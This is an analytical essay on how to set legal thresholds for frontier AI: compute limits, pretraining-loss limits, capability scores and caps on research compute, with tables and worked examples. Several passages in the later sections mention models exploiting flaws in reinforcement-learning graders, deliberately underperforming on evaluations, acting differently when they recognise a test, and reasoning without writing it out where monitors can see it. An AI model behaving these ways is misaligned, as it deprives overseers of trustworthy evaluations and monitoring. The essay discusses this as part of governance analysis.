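A limit on total training compute counts every operation equally, although some improve a model far more than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. The extra training likely used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. With that training and more time to reason, the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48 to 77 percent. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A company can therefore make a model much more capable while adding little to the compute counted towards the limit.

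Distillation makes training compute harder to count. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models to imitate a larger one called Behemoth. If a regulator adds the large model's full training compute to the count for every model that learns from it, even a tiny, weak imitator exceeds the limit. Dividing that compute among the imitators doesn't work either, because each new one would lower the count for the earlier ones.

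The rules also differ on synthetic data. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate it, the Biden order did not, and SB 53 doesn't mention it, so the same model could have different totals under the AI Act and SB 53. Epoch AI adds that even the AI Act's approach may miss newer practices. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had models build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading rules. Developers also train separate reward models to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the compute for these usually isn't counted.

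None of the four rules in the opening table bases duties on the compute a model uses after training, although a larger token budget can make the same model far more capable. Tools like a web browser or a coding environment can also improve its results without further training. The European rules partly make up for this, because the Commission advises providers who contest the presumption to describe the tools they expect the model to use, but that advice covers only models already above the threshold.

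Lawmakers can amend the definition of training compute to cover more of it, as the EU did by including synthetic data. Epoch AI doubts that this will be enough. If better pretraining were the only change, regulators could update the threshold from time to time. But nobody has good measurements of how much each kind of training compute adds to ability, or of how the kinds interact, so counting more kinds does not necessarily give a better total.

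### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the compute thresholds adopted so far were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not justified the particular numbers they chose. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon has more than 20 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much training compute, because Meta trained Llama on far more text. The example is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than against thresholds based on model size. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines compute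 with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for a more modest purpose, as a first filter that picks out models for closer study. They want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training, at little cost, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Both sides reject a permanent threshold and want additional measures, but they disagree about how often the filter fails.

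A first filter may flag many harmless models, since closer study will clear them, but it should not miss dangerous ones. The next table applies the two limits to seven models from Epoch AI's table of time horizons.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | yes | no | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10^25 | yes | no | 19 |
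| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | no | no | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | no | no | 42 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | no | no | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | yes | yes | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | yes | no | 137 |

The European limit covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2 Thinking, whose time horizon is about 11 times as long, which supports Hooker's argument. But the two strongest models in the table both exceed 10^25, as Heim and Koessler would want from a filter for frontier models. The American limit does worse because it covers Grok 4 and probably misses GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is so uncertain that the true figure could be on either side of 10^26. Epoch AI's figures also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European count includes, so some of the models just below 10^25 might exceed the European limit.

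Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is much stronger evidence against the American limit because it doesn't depend on outside estimates. A filter that misses frontier models fails even at the modest task Heim and Koessler give it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan considers training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

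Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, so Anthropic may well be covered. But the law requires a published report only for new models that are above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a state-of-the-art model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without having to publish a report on it.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish similarly said, on the day of the disclosure, that a limit of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some capable models and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The compute limit probably does not fully explain why the incident fell outside regulation. SB 53 also restricts reportable incidents by severity, mostly to those that involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so a lower limit might not have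 made the hack reportable.

McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^25 could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, the proposal is against Anthropic's narrow interest in one respect, because a lower threshold would cover Claude models that are not covered now, while rivals that use more compute for the same ability are already above the higher threshold.

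The disclosure also worries supporters of international limits. backslashN argues that many proposed agreements depend on monitoring every cluster large enough to train an advanced model, and that more efficient training means unmonitored clusters will be sufficient sooner. A reply on the same page objects that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The commenter guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. These are guesses, but they illustrate how one year's progress can bring a model's training compute down to a limit that its predecessor exceeded threefold.

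### Lower, moving and company-level limits

Lowering the American limit to 10^25 would be the simplest fix. It would cover more efficient models at the frontier and match the European limit, so companies could use much of the same paperwork for both. The objection is that it would also cover many others. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft federal bill with this limit. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his warning that the bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

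Cost trends support his forecast. If hardware performance per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year and rental prices fall to match, a training run of 10^25 operations will cost about $5 million in three years, which many startups could afford. But models trained with compute just below the limit will also be far stronger by then. Sacks and McCandlish each describe one of these two changes, and no single compute number can correct for both.

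A limit in dollars automatically allows more compute as chips get cheaper. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test would therefore have gradually raised the effective compute limit. This would have protected small companies, but it would also have exempted even more of the efficient models that Anthropic's disclosure is about.

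A limit set relative to the largest training run has the same weakness, but worse. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the rule covers every model within a factor of ten. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is covered. If a competitor then trains a model with 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit rises to 6 × 10^26, and another Claude model like the first would not be covered, though it would be just as capable. One company's wasteful training run could therefore exempt its rivals from the rule. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a relative limit depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

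A limit that falls as algorithms become more efficient would keep covering models of the same ability, but someone has to choose how fast it falls. After three years, limits based on threefold and sixfold annual gains differ by a factor of eight. A regulator could instead review the limit every year using test results, as the AI Act allows, and lower it when models below it show abilities that previously appeared only above it.

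Basing legal duties on a company's revenue or research spending avoids most of the problems of counting compute. It doesn't matter which model's total includes the compute used for synthetic data or distillation, and a large developer can't escape those duties by training efficiently. Epoch AI lists regulating organisations among the alternatives to better compute measures. California's revenue test takes this approach only in part, because it supplements the compute threshold instead of replacing it.

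A revenue test also misses some developers. A company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model but sell nothing, and it would never face the strictest duties under SB 53. The spending test in Anthropic's proposal would cover such a company, because the company would soon spend more than $1 billion on research and development.

How lawmakers combine the compute and financial tests matters as much as where they set the limits. If a company has to exceed both limits, startups stay exempt until they grow, which addresses much of Sacks' objection. If exceeding either limit is enough, the law immediately covers a startup that trains one large model, as well as a rich company whose models all stay below the compute limit. The either-limit rule misses fewer dangerous models but imposes more unnecessary duties.

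A low compute limit is easier to defend if crossing it triggers only notification and testing of the model, and heavier duties depend on the results. The AI Act instead applies the full set of duties to any model above 10^25 FLOP from the start, and the provider has to prove that the model doesn't belong in that category. With perhaps 165 models above the limit by 2028, most of them well behind the frontier, the Commission would have to judge many requests for exemption or leave ordinary models under rules written for the most advanced ones.

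## Limits based on pretraining loss, capability scores or research compute

Training FLOP measures the compute a developer puts into a model. Better methods get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed limit becomes less suitable every year. In late 2026, researchers inside and outside the leading labs proposed other bases for limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours pretraining loss, a model's error after its first stage of training. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, gives more weight to what the finished model can do. Romeo Dean, who made the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, and Thomas Larsen would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. All of them want to slow or pace the whole industry, which is a more ambitious aim than deciding which models need a safety report.

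### How log-perplexity works

A base model, the product of pretraining, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Researchers show the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test text, take the natural logarithms and average them:

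*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n*

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the four tokens of a short text. Its log-perplexity on that text is 0.80. Its perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect prediction would give a log-perplexity of zero.

The test works only if the model has never seen the text, so OpenAI uses its own unpublished source code. Notes on an OpenAI talk, *GPT 4.5*, quote a speaker who called this code the company's best test text because OpenAI knows it is "not out there".

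### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on November 22, gives OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements since GPT-3.5. He wrote that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stands. The table takes the values from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026). The last column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

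| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
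| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years, loss fell by 0.025. Over the next 11 months it fell by 0.127, five times as much.

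METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 released base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for that ratio as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier rate depends heavily on the starting point, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for three quarters of the decline up to the end of 2025. Without that step, the earlier rate would be only about 0.009 a year.

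The scaling law of 2020 allows a rough conversion into compute. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, effective compute in pretraining rises by

*(old loss / new loss)^20*

This gives a factor of 1.7 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and about 22 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither number is very reliable, because the exponent comes from much smaller models and a different kind of text. But a 1.7-fold gain in almost three years is so far below the industry's trend that OpenAI's pretraining must have stalled or the measurements must be wrong.

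gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a stall. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months, with plenty of spare compute. Pachocki's own explanation is similar. According to 日本時事新聞, he attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part of it to AI systems automating the work.

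The explanation affects any forecast based on the curve. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027 at the recent rate, or in the second half of 2029 at the earlier rate of 0.022. If OpenAI was catching up, the recent rate will probably not last, though the unreleased model is already at 0.732.

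Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits the idea that much of OpenAI's speedup was a recovery from its own stall.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki argues that benchmarks go out of date while loss remains usable. Today's tests would show almost nothing about GPT-2, and GPT-4 got nearly perfect scores on the tests of GPT-2's time. He also thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. After OpenAI switched its internal work on open mathematical problems to a model at about 0.76, that work produced a series of breakthroughs.

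He proposes that by the time anyone first uses models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, developers should have agreed on how to evaluate those models, how to attack one another's safety arguments and what to disclose. Developers should also adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

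An OpenAI study from November 10, described by 日本時事新聞, found that models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A limit on loss would therefore also limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out where it can be monitored. A limit on FLOP does this only indirectly.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't name a value for the first limit or say when it should apply. He also doesn't say who would check the measurements or what would happen to a company that broke its promise. Developers can predict loss quite well, but they can't predict which abilities will come with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the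 loss curve.

### Tokenizers and test texts

Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, and each company splits text into tokens with its own tokenizer. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token without improving its predictions.

Suppose two models predict a file of 10,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 2,000.

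| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the file | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.68 per token would stop model B and allow model A. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference between them. Several OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that this adjustment is easy and that Pachocki had not meant to propose a specific rule.

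The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve doesn't correct for the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer needed 2 percent fewer tokens for the same code, loss per token would rise by about 0.018, several times the recorded improvement of 0.005 from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Some of the flat stretch could then be an artefact of the new tokenizer, but the steep fall in 2026 could be an artefact only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

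Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Individual steps of 0.005 might well be noise. A steady fall over six successive measurements is harder to dismiss as noise, though all six use the same code.

Differences in training data are a harder problem when comparing companies by loss. A model trained on more code predicts code better, even if it has learned nothing else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the losses of models trained on different data would not be comparable. They found that better data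 had made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models and methods. Much of the progress in pretraining thus comes from changes in the data, which also make losses hard to compare.

Companies could agree on one test text, but it would have to stay secret from all of them, or it could end up in their training data. At present each company tests on its own code. Kaplan therefore says one can compare the slopes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their levels.

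The lowest possible loss is also unknown. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 44 percent of the avoidable loss; if it is 0.3, the figure is 22 percent. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

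### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss is a property of the base model, so it doesn't change when reinforcement learning makes the finished model better. His evidence, as summarised by the Japanese site oaoage, comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

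| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed at the start of 2025 not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.90, a limit meant to hold back the strongest models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second test that would catch o3, but then that test, rather than the loss limit, would be restricting the stronger model.

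The two measures also show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in February 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Benchmark scores can rise with that skill while loss barely moves, and OpenAI's models have combined the skill with low loss in different proportions over the years. Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

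Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss through how they arrange training or format the test. Under a limit, a company would want its loss to look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a company could easily raise its loss while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. It might, for instance, train on less code of the kind in the test. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately raising loss on a known text would be trivial, but considers loss harder to game than most other plausible measures. Both can be right, since the danger depends mainly on whether the company knows the test text, as it always does when the text is its own source code.

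The third objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining beyond some point will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies could spend a halt finding better ways to train. If methods became three times as efficient during a one-year halt, the first training run afterwards could use three times the effective compute of the last run before the halt, on the same hardware.

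### Capability scores as a limit

Kaplan wants to use several measures side by side, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in September for stages based on what AI systems can do and how safe they prove to be.

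A limit on capability scores would correct the main defect of a limit on FLOP or loss. If a more efficient method makes a model more capable, its score rises, whether the improvement came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better data. The regulator would not need to estimate algorithmic efficiency to keep the limit at the right level.

But a developer knows the score only after it has trained the model. Forecasts can help a little, but those of Pimpale and colleagues for frontier models were typically off by 8 to 20 percentage points on individual benchmarks, so a company could plan in good faith to stay below a limit and still exceed it. It could reduce that risk by testing unfinished versions during reinforcement learning. Loss would also help because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His position and Pachocki's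 are therefore closer than they first appear, since loss could serve as an early warning while capability tests determine whether a model exceeds the limit.

Scores can be compared across companies only if their models take the same tests under the same conditions. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores or compare them directly with the public ones. An agreement would also have to fix the number of tokens a model may use, since AISI found that the same models could complete cybersecurity tasks seven times as long when allowed more tokens.

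Companies can lower their scores on purpose, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated. Tests that are hard enough for new models are also running out. KIberblick reports METR's finding that the length of task that AI agents complete half the time now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. An evaluator whose longest task takes a human expert a week would need ten-week tasks a year later, and would have to pay experts to attempt them for comparison. Kinniment and colleagues mention this growing difficulty in their title. Evaluators may therefore have little evidence of where a new model stands relative to a fixed points limit when they need to know.

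### Capping the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies keep their chips but use fewer to improve AI and more to serve customers. The proposal avoids measuring models, and its accounting has four steps.

A company first logs everything that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip type, the number of chip-hours and who started the job. Entries for research jobs also link to their code and data. Entries for jobs that run a finished model also record the model and how many tokens it processed.

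The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. In the third step, it publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates, an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work. An outside auditor then checks the disclosure.

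Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures, which are not data from any lab:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows make up the 66 percent that counts as capabilities work. That starting point is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about 71 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. In a second invented example, with a cap, capabilities work gets 20 percent and customers get 51 percent.

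The cap would cover experiments on new methods as well as large training runs, which is why Stein-Perlman prefers it to a limit on loss. Under a limit on loss, a company that may not train a stronger model can still develop better algorithms to use later. Having less compute for experiments would slow that work.

Defining capabilities work is the hardest part. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes AI at all more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. That includes improving algorithms and data, training stronger models, and using AI internally for either purpose. They concede that they have no crisp definition. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably could reduce accidents and also produce a better product, so their rule would count it. A broad definition is harder to abuse, but it also makes companies cut safety research that has commercial benefits.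 They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing outside it can improve capabilities much.

The conversion to H100-equivalents can matter as much as the definition. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for research and 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s to serve customers, all around the clock.

| Conversion | GB300s in H100-equivalents | Research share |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 50,000 | 67% |
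| Inference Performance Index (AI agents) | 500,000 | 17% |

The company exceeds a 20 percent cap under one conversion rate and meets it under the other, even though the same chips are doing the same work. Dean and Larsen propose publishing the conversion rates, which would let outsiders notice this but wouldn't show which rate is right. Arithmetic speed is the safer choice for a cap on research, because the inference index measures how well a chip serves AI agents.

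A cap on research's share of compute also doesn't limit the amount. A company that cuts the share from 66 to 20 percent reduces its research compute 3.3-fold. If its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 16 months and then keeps growing as fast as before. Slowing progress for longer would require shrinking the permitted share every year or adding a second limit to the agreement, in H100-equivalent hours.

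Anthropic took a first step towards this kind of disclosure in September 2026, when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. Anthropic also measured how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents' actions. It expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. A company's own snapshot is a useful baseline, but a cap would require other companies to publish theirs using the same categories.

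### How the alternatives compare

The table applies the criteria for a good legal threshold, with training compute for comparison.

| Measure | Known in advance | Comparable across labs | Hard to game | Stable in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | If labs count the same work | Partly; distillation and synthetic data blur the count | No; the same FLOP buys more ability each year |
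| Pretraining loss | Yes, fairly accurately | Only with a shared text and an adjustment for tokenizers | No, if the lab knows the test text | For base models, but not for finished ones |
| Capability score | Only roughly | With the same tests and token budget | No; a lab can train a model to underperform | Yes, while good tests exist |
| Share of compute for research | Yes; the lab sets it | With the same definition and chip conversion | Only with audited logs | No; a fixed share of growing compute is a growing amount |

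Research compute does best on the first criterion, because a company can decide its allocation before it starts any job and correct it every week. Pretraining loss comes second, and a capability score does worst. However, a capability score is the only one of the four that directly measures what most people want to limit.

Gaming is harder to detect under limits on loss or capability scores than under limits on research compute. If a model's loss is suspiciously high or its score suspiciously low, outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether the company hid something inside the model. Chips are physical objects that draw power and leave logs, so an auditor can check the hours a company reports. But deciding whether a given experiment improved capabilities still takes judgement.

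Every alternative would depend on access to company secrets. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. An auditor with this kind of access could confirm that a company had kept to a limit, but the public and rival companies would have to take the auditor's word for it, and the rivals would have to hold back in return.
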